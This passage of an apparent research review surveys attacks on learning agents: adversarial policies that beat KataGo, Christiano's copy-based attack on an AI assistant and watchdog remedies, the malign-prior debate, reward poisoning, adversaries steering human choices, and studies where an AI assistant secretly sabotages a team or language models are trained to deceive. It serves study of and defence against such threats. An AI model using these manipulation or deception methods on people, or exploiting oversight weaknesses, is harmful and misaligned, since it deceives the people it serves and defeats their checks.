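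A detailed model of an agent can also fail on later or earlier versions of the same program. As the passing adversary trained against the latest KataGo, its win rate against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training fell to around 22%.

Finding the ring strategy took far more effort than using it. The second adversary played about a million games and used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. KataGo did not learn from its losses, and the adversary could query KataGo's network without limit. Human players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had discovered either weakness.

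Wang and colleagues didn't find it with simple guesses either. They wrote several crude attacks by hand, such as playing random moves near the edge of the board. The edge attack won up to 45% of games when KataGo played first and without search, but none of the crude attacks worked well once KataGo searched with even 4 visits. One earlier version of KataGo, playing without search, did lose every game to an opponent that played entirely at random. So an attacker who knows almost nothing about an agent may still depend on a person or program that has studied it closely.

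### Three attempts to defend the Go programs

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original ring adversary lost all 50 test games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this new version of KataGo, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

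Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo with more of this training, and two other defences. For the first, they trained a victim to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new victim, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a Go program built around a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. They tried a transformer because Wu had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings.

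| Defence | New adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary in the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
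| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones, apparently planning to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

The transformer also lost, so convolution cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that learns by playing against itself meets only opponents with its own blind spots, so neither side learns to attack a ring. Their strongest evidence that such programs share a blind spot is that the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer with 512 visits.

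The separately trained adversary still found another ring, even though it never saw the victims from the first eight rounds and used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the final victim. Human players find the rings from different rounds much alike and about equally easy to defend against, but a victim that had learned to handle one didn't reliably handle the next.

The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the last victim in the nine-round contest was almost safe from the separately trained adversary, whereas the original KataGo had lost 97% of games to the first ring adversary at that setting. Protecting a program against any one fixed attack also took relatively little computation. In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. An attacker who had to commit to a strategy before the defender trained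 would therefore usually lose. In these experiments, though, the attacker could keep practising against a victim that no longer changed. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while adversaries are still learning to exploit it.

### Reading the victim's internal state

The Go adversaries could run the victim's network but not look inside it. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, measured how much looking inside would help. They used a simulated football game in which each program controls a team of eleven players, and trained adversaries against 20 targets for 50 million time steps each.

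One type of adversary saw only the game. A second also saw the target's estimate of how well it was doing and the probabilities it assigned to its possible next actions. A third saw the activity in the last internal layer of the target's network, and a fourth saw all of this. Casper and colleagues scored the adversaries in net points per game.

All three types of adversary that could see inside the target learned faster and finished with better scores than the black-box adversary. The two that saw the internal layer did best, and after 5 million steps they were doing as well as the black-box adversary did after 50 million. This reduction in practice matters when trials are expensive or the target's owner limits them.

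These adversaries used the target's internals during play as well as to find a weakness, reading them at every step of every game before choosing an action. The target computes its next action from the layer they could see, so part of their advantage may be a milder form of Janken's in rock-paper-scissors, which comes from seeing the opponent's move as it forms. Casper and colleagues note that a program's developers usually have such access and attackers usually don't, which makes the method more useful for finding faults before release.

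Access to the internals can also be useless if the attacker looks at the wrong thing. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) attacked 24 networks that had learned chess only from lists of moves. The adversary plays White, must make legal moves, and succeeds if the network replies with an illegal one.

Twelve of the networks had learned from games made up of random legal moves. Against these, an adversary that moved at random succeeded in 67% to 98% of games, depending on the network. A better-informed adversary, which tried each of its legal moves on the network and chose the one that made some illegal reply most likely, succeeded in 97% to 100%. A third adversary used a decoder that reconstructs the board position from the network's internal activity. It chose the moves that made this reconstruction as wrong as possible, and did worse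 than random play against all twelve networks. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that, in most of the networks, the decoded position has no causal role in choosing the next move.

Random play isn't always so effective. It succeeded in only 15% of games against a network trained in the usual way on 8 million games played by chess engines, and in 11% against one trained on 16 million games between people.

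### No code, a reconstruction, or the real thing

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, June 2026) was the most direct test of how good a model of the agent has to be. It asked language models to reconstruct 75 hidden programs across five competitive games, including poker and a contest between snakes on a grid. Some of the programs were more than 400 lines long.

The language model watched the hidden program play 20 opponents in each of five rounds. It could also write up to five opponents of its own per round, designed to provoke revealing reactions. It then submitted a program meant to behave like the hidden one. Rahmani and colleagues compared the two programs' actions in the same situations, scoring the difference from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). They also measured how much of the gap between a simple starter program and the hidden program the submitted program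 had closed.

The twelve language models closed between 34% and 72% of that distance on average. GPT-5 did best but gained little from designing its own opponents, which reduced its average distance from 0.16 to 0.15. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained more, and its average distance fell from 0.26 to 0.20. Programs that played better were barely harder to reconstruct.

Rahmani and colleagues then tested whether a reconstruction helps someone win. Five language models each wrote programs to beat 20 of the targets in four of the games. They revised their programs over five rounds after seeing the results. Each challenger worked under three conditions:

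- it knew only the rules of the game;
- it also had a reconstruction of the target's code;
- it had the target's real code.

On average, all five challengers won more often with an imperfect reconstruction than with the rules alone, and more often still with the real code.

Rahmani and colleagues used the five targets in each game that the language models had reconstructed best, so the results don't show how quickly the benefit grows with accuracy or how poor a reconstruction can be before it stops helping. They also told the challengers to write sound programs first and to avoid fragile tricks that would work only against the exact code. This probably reduced the advantage of having the real code, since an exact copy is most useful for such tricks.

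The worse a challenger did against a target without any code, the more it tended to gain from a reconstruction, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.66 for the five challengers. GPT-5 gained a lot from the real code in the first round, but this advantage shrank towards zero as it learned from results what would beat the target. Weaker challengers hardly improved without the code, so their advantage from having it lasted.

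A few rounds of trial and error therefore helped GPT-5 nearly as much as the target's source code did. But the targets could not change their strategies between rounds or hide how they played. If they had done either, earlier rounds would have been a less reliable guide.

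## Deceiving an agent by running copies of it, from the mid-2010s

Wang and colleagues' Go adversaries ran KataGo's network to find out what it would probably play next. An adversary can also use copies of an agent to influence how the agent acts. If the agent knows that copies of it may exist and can't tell whether it is one of them, it may start acting the way the adversary has decided a copy should act.

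### A message about a thousand copies

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), described this attack in *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, a post on the website Arbital. He imagined an agent, A, that manages a user's computer by predicting what the user would do and then doing it. For each task there is a 1% chance that the user decides instead, and A learns from the decision. A looks safe because it does only what it expects the user to do.

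A receives a message telling it to run a program called P. According to the message, P starts N copies of A, each in A's exact current state. Inside P, a program called X makes every decision that would have gone to the user, and X responds to this message by running P. The message also says that an attacker may already have taken over the computer, in which case P is already running.

The user would delete the message, so the original A should delete it too. But a copy's "user" is X, and a copy that imitates X should run P. So A has to estimate the probability that it is a copy.

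Let q be the probability that anyone runs the copies. The expected number of copies reading the message is then qN, alongside one original, so A might put the probability that it is a copy at

qN/(qN + 1).

With N = 1,000 and q = 0.01, this is 10/11, or about 0.91.

A's choice also affects q, since the copies will exist if A runs P. If the attack is already under way with probability ε, and A runs P with probability p, then q = ε + p − εp. Suppose ε is 0.01 and A starts out certain to delete the message, so q is 0.01. A then concludes that it should run P with probability 0.91. That raises q to about 0.91, which raises p further, and both settle at about 0.999.

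Christiano also considers a more cautious count, in which A is one of N + 1 identical agents if the copies run, so its overall probability of being a copy is qN/(N + 1). For a fixed q of 0.01, that is just under 1%. But when A's choice feeds back into q, the solution is p = εN/(εN + 1), which is 0.91 again. By either method, an attacker can bring p close to 1 by making N much larger than 1/ε. Claiming a larger N in a message takes no extra effort, although A may doubt that anyone could run so many copies.

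The copies are exact simulations, but the attacker doesn't have to understand A to make them, because A's state is already on the computer and P only has to duplicate it. If A deletes the message and no attack is under way, nobody runs a copy.

A's model of the user is correct throughout. A's mistake is to assume, by induction, that whoever supplied its feedback in the past will keep supplying it. A's memories fit the rules "the user decides" and "the user decided until now, and X decides from here on" equally well. A copy has the same memories as the original, so A can't use them to tell which rule applies.

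A could also ignore the copies, which is Christiano's third possibility. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) suggests a reason. It bases what an agent should expect to experience next on universal induction from the agent's present state. In one example, someone runs an accurate simulation of a person called Charlie, then places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside Charlie's house. Nothing in Charlie's state made the rabbit likely, so the person running the simulation is now watching an "unlikely Changeling" instead of the original Charlie. By the same reasoning, A would give little weight to an unexplained switch from the user to X, but A, unlike Charlie, has received a message that explains the switch.

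### Christiano's remedies

Christiano has least confidence in special training among the several remedies he discusses. Developers could run many copies of A on other machines and later delete them, so that A learns to predict what happens on one "real" computer. They could also occasionally reset A to earlier saved states, to teach it to ignore replays of its history. But A might instead learn to predict whichever experiences won't be erased, and an attacker could exploit this by keeping its copies. An attacker could also simulate A's whole training, including the "real" computer.

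Alternatively, developers could express the user's judgment as a program, perhaps an emulation of the user's brain, and have A imitate that program instead of whoever answers its questions. If the program were too slow to run often, A would have to rely on its beliefs about what the program would output. A would then need to understand the code well enough to rule out tampering.

Sharing feedback among many assistants would also help. If a million of them received the message at once and each had a 1% chance of consulting its user, about 10,000 would consult their users, who would delete it. The other assistants would quickly learn from those decisions that this particular simulation wasn't happening. But assistants that had already run P might change their future behaviour and cause more failures before the correction arrived. Christiano therefore suggests slowing down any action that could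 be catastrophic.

A "watchdog", a second system that checks A's proposed actions, could ask the user about any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being a critical failure. Even if the watchdog, like A, thought it was probably in a simulation, it would still ask as long as it gave at least a one-in-a-million chance to being outside one. In the example, A ends up with about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the original, so a watchdog that reasoned the same way would ask. The attacker would need about a million copies to prevent this. Christiano mainly worries about the burden of constant checking and whether anyone can build a watchdog that is cautious enough.

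*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a related guarantee for an imitator that asks its human demonstrator for help less and less often. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the paper gives an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead.

Christiano is most hopeful about remedies that depend on understanding how A reasons. The user doesn't normally wonder whether they are talking to a real person, and developers could try to build an A that doesn't act on such doubts either. This A could know that copies of it might exist and still do what the user would do.

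He concludes that the problem probably won't be central to controlling AI, partly because there are many possible remedies. He also expects fairly weak reasoners to fail this way long before such failures could be catastrophic, which would give developers a warning. That may be too optimistic, since a system too weak to follow the argument in the message would delete the message and seem safe.

### Simulators inside a Solomonoff predictor

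In a more abstract version of Christiano's argument, nobody sends a message, and the simulators exist only inside the predictor's own hypotheses. Solomonoff's mixture gives weight to every program that might have produced the data. A short program could compute a whole universe with simple physics, in which intelligent beings eventually evolve. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* restates the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

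1. The beings realise that someone in another universe might use such a mixture to make important decisions.
2. They simulate other universes to find out what data the mixture is predicting, such as the recording from a camera on Earth.
3. They reproduce that data somewhere in their own universe, so that a program that computes their universe and reads from that place predicts the camera correctly.
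4. At an important moment, they output something false that serves their interests.

Suppose only two programs have predicted everything correctly so far, an honest one and the simulators', and the simulators' program is 10 bits shorter. It has 1,024 times the weight of the honest program, and this ratio doesn't change while both keep predicting correctly. When the simulators output something false, the mixture gives that output a probability of about 99.9%. The error adds about ten points to the mixture's total penalty, which stays well within its bound. The simulators' program then loses all its weight, but the simulators may have needed only one error, like Russell's farmer.

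If their program were 10 bits longer than the honest one, the false prediction would get a probability of only about 0.1%. The argument therefore depends on the relative lengths of programs that nobody has written.

Limiting the mixture to programs that a computer can run doesn't remove the problem. According to a comment on the post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a version with limits on program length and running time keeps a similar bound on errors. That bound would also allow one confident error at a bad moment.

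Michael Cohen, a computer scientist, debated the argument with Christiano in 2021. Cohen objected that the beings can't see which parts of their universe the program outputs. For any program that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes a 0, so they can't tell what effect their actions will have. Christiano replied that the beings could write their data in many places at once and needed only some of their guesses to be right. He added that a camera on Earth is also an arbitrary place to read data from, so the honest program needs many bits to specify it.

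In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) focus on a rival program that has no beings in it. Christiano's simulators choose which data to reproduce by sampling from worlds where important decisions depend on a predictor they could exploit. The rival program could sample from the same worlds directly. Both programs would have to pick out Earth and the right place on it, so Cohen and Hutter claim that the beings only add complexity. The rival program also contains no one with a reason to lie. They add that if the version with beings really were simpler, people should believe that something like Descartes' demon has arranged everything they have observed.

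Cohen had earlier guessed, with wide margins, that the route through the beings would take about 96 bits and the direct program about 30. A difference of 66 bits would give the direct program nearly 10²⁰ times as much weight. Christiano, by contrast, thought that writing the predictor's own weighting of programs into a program probably takes more bits than describing simple physics in which living things eventually discover that weighting. Cohen and Hutter's objection is strong enough to leave Christiano's conclusion unproved, but neither side has calculated the programs' lengths.

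Another objection is that nobody, including the beings, can compute the full mixture. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the beings therefore can't simulate anyone who uses it. A reply to the post suggests assuming that competent beings would find a good enough approximation.

Mathematicians can also avoid the difficulty by giving the hypotheses access to the predictor. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) studies hypotheses that can consult the predictor's own forecasts and revise some of them. A deceptive hypothesis could copy all but one of the forecasts, but copying doesn't increase its influence if the predictor is a weighted average of hypotheses. A hypothesis gains weight only when it gives the actual data a higher probability than the predictor does, and a copy gives the same probability. If it starts with a weight of 1/1,000,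 it still has that weight when it changes a forecast, so it can move the predictor's forecast by at most 0.1 percentage points. Simulators therefore can't gain control just by modeling the predictor perfectly, because they need a better model of the data than the predictor has.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* takes the argument more seriously than its author once did, though with many reservations. Its reason is that Solomonoff induction doesn't expect to be running on a computer inside the universe it predicts. Any real predictor does run inside that universe, so this looks like an exploitable mistake. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that the argument doesn't need Solomonoff's mixture. Christiano's A, for example, can be at risk without using the mixture, since it only has to take seriously the idea that it is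 in a simulation.

### What a simulator has to get right

P can duplicate A perfectly because A's state is on the computer. A simulator without access to the agent's state has to build both the agent and a world the agent can't distinguish from its own. A discussion of PreDCA, a proposal by alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, was about how closely the simulated world has to match the real one.

PreDCA stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance. An AI following PreDCA would use its model of the world to find every agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. It would then pick out its human user, partly by looking for agents whose actions affect it very quickly. It would infer what the user wants from what the user did before the AI existed. A simulator could also have prevented the AI from existing, so an AI that believed it was in a simulation might mistake the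 simulator for its user.

Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, doubted that the AI could filter out such impostors by checking whether they think like humans, because the impostors could imitate humans too closely. Kosoy replied that she no longer thought this check necessary. Soto then asked whether a simulator could make its own influence reach the AI faster than the user's by changing the physics of the simulated world.

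Kosoy answered that a simulation has to match what the AI observes, or the AI will reject the hypothesis that it is in one. The simulation must include the user and the AI responding to each other at the speed the AI observes. Soto pointed out that this restricts the simulator only where the AI is certain. The simulator could still make tiny changes where the AI is unsure, for example inside the user's brain, to delay the user's influence slightly. Kosoy thought a slight delay wouldn't matter, because the AI would accept anyone whose influence arrived within a set time limit as a possible user. She was more concerned about a simulation so coarse that the simulated user no longer counted as an agent, and said dealing with this would probably take more mathematics.

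A simulation can be wrong about anything the agent hasn't observed and can't infer. This gives the simulator a lot of freedom when the agent knows little, but less as the agent learns and makes more checks.

Suppose an agent suspects that its world is a small simulation. It could ask what seems to be a large data centre to factor a very large number, then use the factors in its later work, where wrong ones would cause visible errors. The simulator could do the calculation, which might take more computing power than it has. Otherwise, it would have to alter the agent's memories so that the agent believed the check had succeeded, and keep altering them wherever the factors came up again. That takes a detailed understanding of how the agent thinks, which is much more than P needed to duplicate A. (Developers who test AI models in invented situations face a milder form of this problem, because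 the models may suspect a test.)

A simulator has some advantages too. It can delete any run in which the agent becomes suspicious and start again from a saved state. If it also supplies the agent's random bits, it can make the agent choose a number whose factors the simulator already knows. The agent can prevent that by choosing the number before being copied.

### Environments that run the agent

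An environment can also use a copy of an agent to respond to what the agent would have done. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) calls this an extended environment. An ordinary environment computes the next observation and reward from the history so far. An extended environment also receives the agent's program, which it can run on any history, including one in which the agent does something it would never do.

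In their Tempting Button environment, the agent sees a button on 25% of turns. It gets +1 for pushing the button and −1 for not pushing it. On the other 75% of turns, its action makes no difference. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent to check whether it would push a button if there were one, and gives the real agent −1 if so and +1 if not. Pushing a button never has a bad consequence later, yet an agent that always pushes averages −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages +0.5.

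An agent that pushes a fraction s of the time has an average score of 0.5 − s. The last column of this table shows how often four standard learning programs pushed, calculated with that formula from their scores after 100,000 turns each.

| Learner | Average reward per turn | Equivalent rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | almost 100% |
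| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four did worse than an agent that tossed a coin, which would average zero. They learned from the rewards for pushing, but could not connect the penalties on other turns with what they would have done.

The environment can make pushing a bad policy even with an imperfect copy of the agent. Suppose a fraction c of its predictions about whether the agent would push are correct. Always pushing then averages 1 − 1.5c and never pushing averages 1.5c − 1, so never pushing is better whenever c is above two thirds. An environment could probably reach that accuracy with most agents by counting how often they push real buttons. Tossing a coin doesn't change the agent's average reward if the copy pushes as often as the agent does, even if the two use different random bits.

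Extended environments can also depend on what the agent would do in situations that never occur, where past behaviour is a poorer guide. Instead of running a copy, an environment might send the agent down one path, rewind itself and then send the agent down another. But as Alexander and colleagues point out, the agent would remember the first path, which could change what it did on the second.

They also tested a simple change to the agent, which they call a reality check. Before acting, the agent checks whether its history contains any action it wouldn't have taken. If so, it concludes that the history isn't real and repeats its first action from then on. The agent's real history never contains such an action, so the change affects only its copies.

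The reality check helps in an environment that rewards the agent for acting as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. A copy given that false history soon finds an action in it that the copy wouldn't have taken, and from then on repeats a single action. The environment then rewards only that action, which is easy to learn. Alexander and colleagues combined this environment with a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and ran DQN and PPO for 10,000 attempts each. Both did significantly better with the reality check.

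The tests used learners modified so that two copies with the same training would always act alike. Without this change, a copy's behaviour might not show what the real agent would have done.

The reality check doesn't help with the Tempting Button, because the copy's history contains only actions the agent really took, with a button added at the end. The copy therefore has no reason to freeze.

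## Steering learners and people by shaping what they experience, from 2020

A cuckoo chick gets reed warblers to raise it without any model of a warbler, whereas the Tempting Button environment has to run a copy of an agent to decide how to respond to it. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, explained how reed warbler chicks beg for food and how the common cuckoo exploits the parents' response. The parents respond to both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear. A cuckoo chick has pushed the warblers' own eggs or young out of the nest, so it has only one mouth to show, and it makes up for this by calling about as fast as a whole brood.

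Cuckoo chicks that happened to call faster got more food from warblers and left more descendants. Over many generations of this trial and error, cuckoos evolved to exploit the warblers' weakness without having to work out how warblers decide how much food to bring.

Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, use the term mind-reading for one animal's prediction of what another will do. They argue that manipulation can evolve without mind-reading, but that mind-reading by the victim often makes manipulation possible. An animal that watches others for clues to their behaviour has senses tuned to those clues. This gives a manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system", because the manipulator can produce a clue without the behaviour that usually follows. The runner in Gleave and colleagues' experiments had a similar weakness, and was almost completely safe when it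 could no longer see the adversary.

Krebs and Dawkins expected animals with conflicting interests to evolve signals that take a lot of resources to produce, as receivers become more resistant and signallers strengthen their signals in response. Animals with shared interests would need only what *Co-operative and competitive signalling* calls "conspiratorial whispers". The paper tests this theory with a simple signalling game. A manipulator that improves only from one generation to the next can fall behind a victim that learns within its lifetime.

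### Changing what an agent's actions pay

Someone who controls an agent's rewards can steer it much faster than natural selection could. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards what to do in each situation. The attacker chooses a target policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. It then changes the rewards or the effects of actions just enough to make that policy the best by a margin ε. The attacker knows the environment completely, but all it knows about the agent is that it learns well enough for its regret per step to fall towards zero.

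Suppose a hen chooses each day between a field, where it gets 0.8 units of food, and a coop, where it gets 0.5. The farmer wants it to choose the coop, so he decides to make the coop better than the field by a margin of 0.1. The table shows three ways to do this, and how much food each requires him to add or remove over 1,000 days if the hen still tries the field on 100 of them.

| Change | Field pays | Coop pays | Total change over 1,000 days |
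|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the field by 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Raise the coop by 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 360 |
| Lower the field and raise the coop by 0.2 each | 0.6 | 0.7 | 200 |

If the hen planned its whole life from one false description of the farm, the last option would need the smallest distortion, because it changes no number by more than 0.2. But if the hen learns day by day, lowering the field's reward takes far less distortion overall, because the farmer changes nothing on days when the hen does what he wants. A hen that learns well tries the worse option on a shrinking share of days, so the farmer's average distortion per day falls towards zero.

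For environments with many situations, or states, Rakhsha and colleagues give a formula for this cheaper attack. It lowers the reward for each unwanted action a in state s by

χ(s, a) = (ρ′ − ρ + ε)/μ′(s),

or by nothing if that number is negative. Here ρ is the average reward of the target policy, ρ′ is the average reward of a policy that differs from it only by taking action a in state s, and μ′(s) is the share of time that this second policy spends in s. The hen has only one state, so μ′ is 1 and the formula gives 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. In a state that takes up a tenth of the agent's time, a margin of 0.1 would take a change of 1.0 even if the two policies started out equally good.

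Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to compare the target policy only with policies that differ from it in one state. With 100 states and two actions in each state, that means 100 comparisons instead of about 10³⁰.

In this setting, an attacker can always succeed by changing rewards, but not always by changing what actions lead to. For example, if every state gives the same reward, changing where actions lead cannot make one policy better than another. When the second kind of attack is possible, the attacker can make unwanted actions lead more often to the state with the worst prospects. In a simulated environment with four states, this attack became impossible once the margin exceeded 0.85.

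Low regret therefore gives an agent no protection against this attack. The agent quickly settles on the action that earns the most reward in the environment it experiences, and the attacker has chosen which action that is. The hen at the coop has almost no regret when measured by the rewards it received, but it earns 0.3 less a day than it would have earned in the field without the farmer's interference.

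### When the attacker starts with no knowledge

The farmer needed to know what the field and the coop pay. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, drop that requirement. They give the example of a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to influence a shopping site's ranking system, knowing little about the market or the algorithm. Their attacker meets a long series of learners in the same environment, and sees only their situations, their actions and the true rewards. It proceeds in three steps:

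1. For the first learners, replace every reward with the toss of a fair coin, worth 1 or 0, whatever the learner did.
2. Record the true rewards and what each action led to.
3. When the record is good enough, calculate reward changes that would work in every environment consistent with it, and use them on all the remaining learners.

The coin makes every action equally good, but a good learner still has to try them all. If it had hardly tried some action, it couldn't tell this environment from one in which that action gave slightly more reward. To reliably find a good policy in either environment, it has to try the action often enough to check. The attacker can therefore get any good learner to explore the environment on its behalf, without knowing how the learner works.

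The attacker can make up for remaining uncertainty by changing the rewards more. If the farmer knows only that the field's reward is between 0.7 and 0.9 and the coop's is between 0.4 and 0.6, he can lower the field's reward by 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6. This is 0.2 more than he needed, but it works for any values in those ranges. Halving such an excess takes about four times as many observations.

The limit on the average cost is higher than for an attacker who knows the environment, and the difference has two parts. The first is the cost of exploring, which is roughly proportional to k₀/L, where L is the total number of learners and k₀ is the most learners the attacker needs for exploration. Since k₀ grows only with the logarithm of L, this part becomes small when there are many learners. If exploration took 500 of 50,000 learners, for example, it would use 1% of them. The second part is the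 excess in the reward changes, which adds to the cost only when a learner departs from the target policy.

These proofs cover environments small enough for the attacker to estimate every reward and the effect of every action. They assume that the attacker controls every reward and that the learners never suspect manipulation. Under these conditions, the attacker doesn't need a model of the agent, but having one can save time. Rakhsha and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of attackers that can read a learner's current estimate of each action's value. Such an attacker can sometimes impose its policy exponentially faster than one whose reward changes ignore the learner's progress.

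### An adversary trained on human choices

An adversary can't practise on people millions of times, as it can on a program. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, let it practise on a model of them instead:

1. Record people doing an ordinary version of a task, and train a small neural network to predict each choice from the person's earlier choices and what followed them.
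2. Train a second program, the adversary, to steer that network towards the choices it wants.
3. Let the adversary decide what new people experience.

They tried this on three tasks, with participants from an online marketplace for paid work. The first task came from Dan and Loewenstein (2019). Their paper, *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to find out whether mathematical models of choice can steer people better than general principles of psychology. In each of 100 rounds, a person chooses one of two squares and sees a happy or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares carry a reward. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square overall, so it can't simply reward one square more often.

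In the second task, people press a key when they see a common symbol and hold back when they see a rare one. The adversary chooses when the rare symbols appear, but not how many there are. In the third task, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can pass some of them to a trustee. The amount passed is tripled, and the trustee chooses how much of it to return. The adversary plays the trustee and tries to earn as much as possible.

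| Task | People used to train the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the adversary's square 70% of the time, against a baseline of 50% |
| Press or hold back | 770 | 139 | They made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with symbols in random order |
| Trust game | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random |

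In the squares task, the adversary put rewards on its own square when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was likely to avoid that one. The person therefore missed most of the other square's rewards. Some simulated players tended to return to the adversary's square after trying the other one and getting no reward. The adversary rewarded the other square just after they had left it.

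In the trust game, the adversary made high repayments at first, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Like the farmer, it built up trust before breaking it. A second adversary, which aimed for equal earnings, played with another 155 people and reduced the gap between the players' earnings, so the method can steer people towards fairness as well as against their interests.

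The model was crude compared with a person. Dezfouli and colleagues considered networks with three to ten units in the layer that stores information about past rounds. In 2026, *Attractor Inversion* analysed the task with the squares and the one with the rare symbols using networks with only four such units. It found that the adversary changes the state that a person's preferences return to when no reward comes, instead of pushing each choice separately. It also proposed a way to check reward schedules for hidden steering.

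The adversary had more information about the individual in some tasks than in others. In the squares task and the trust game, the network tracked each person's choices, so the adversary could respond to them. In the rare-symbol task, the adversary received no information about how the person was doing. It still caused about 23% more errors, mainly by placing more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

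The model did have to describe the right kind of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning programs, and it got them to choose its target square 73% of the time. Against the network trained on people, it managed only 58%. The adversary trained for people got 76% from that network but only 55% from Q-learners. An adversary with the wrong model therefore kept between a fifth and a third of its effect above 50%, while the adversary trained for people kept about three quarters when it moved from the network to real people. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) tested four language models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, on the squares and the trust game, and found that their weaknesses also differed.

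An adversary can sometimes base its model of people on published research instead of fitting one to data. In *Learning to Lie*, three people answer trivia questions with an AI assistant that secretly tries to make the team fail. The assistant predicts how the people's trust in it will change and uses these predictions to influence the group's decisions. One version used a model of trust inspired by earlier literature, another used a model learned from data, and both harmed the team effectively.

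### Reasoning about what the victim believes

Dezfouli and colleagues' network predicts choices without representing anyone's beliefs. An agent with a theory of mind also represents what others believe, and perhaps what they believe about its own beliefs. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent can exploit another by reasoning one level deeper.

In each of twelve rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver thinks the sender either makes offers at random or wants to keep as much as it can. Refusing a low offer can lead a selfish sender to offer more, but it only loses the receiver money if the sender is random. A receiver that believes the sender is random therefore accepts every offer.

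The deeper sender simulates this reasoning. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is making random offers. The sender then switches to low offers. A random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers with equal probability, so a run of low offers is as likely as any other sequence. The receiver keeps accepting, and the sender gets 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much the sender wants from each round.

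This sender has a nearly complete model of the receiver, missing only the random variation in the receiver's choices. But Alon and colleagues did not compare this sender with one that follows a simple rule, such as "start high, then cut your offers". Dezfouli and colleagues' trustee reached a similar pattern with a much cruder model.

Alon and colleagues conclude that deception requires theory of mind. This follows partly from their definition of deception, which requires a deceiver to reason more deeply than its victim. A cuckoo chick isn't a deceiver by that definition, even though it manipulates the warblers that raise it.

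The receiver can also protect itself without understanding the sender. Alon and colleagues gave it two checks: whether the pattern of offers is typical of any sender it knows about, and whether its total earnings are within the range it should expect. If no known type of sender passes both, the receiver refuses all further offers. The sender knows this, so it has to vary its offers and pay more to keep up the disguise. Overall, the gap between the players' earnings shrank. When the checks were strict, however, the receiver sometimes stopped accepting offers from a sender that really was random.

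The receiver's threat to refuse low offers works because the sender can predict it. A sender that followed a fixed routine would keep making low offers, and the receiver's refusals would leave both with nothing.

### Whether a better model makes a better deceiver

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Along*, trained deception and knowledge of the victim separately. One language model, the guard, knows a secret, such as which department and team an employee works in. Another, the questioner, tries to learn it. The guard must leave the questioner confident in a wrong answer. This is harder when the questioner already knows something, such as the employee's division, because it can then catch some lies.

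Xiao and colleagues trained guards based on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. They rewarded some guards for fooling the questioner, some for correctly estimating what the questioner had known at the start, and some for both. The reward for estimating correctly did not depend on whether the guard fooled the questioner.

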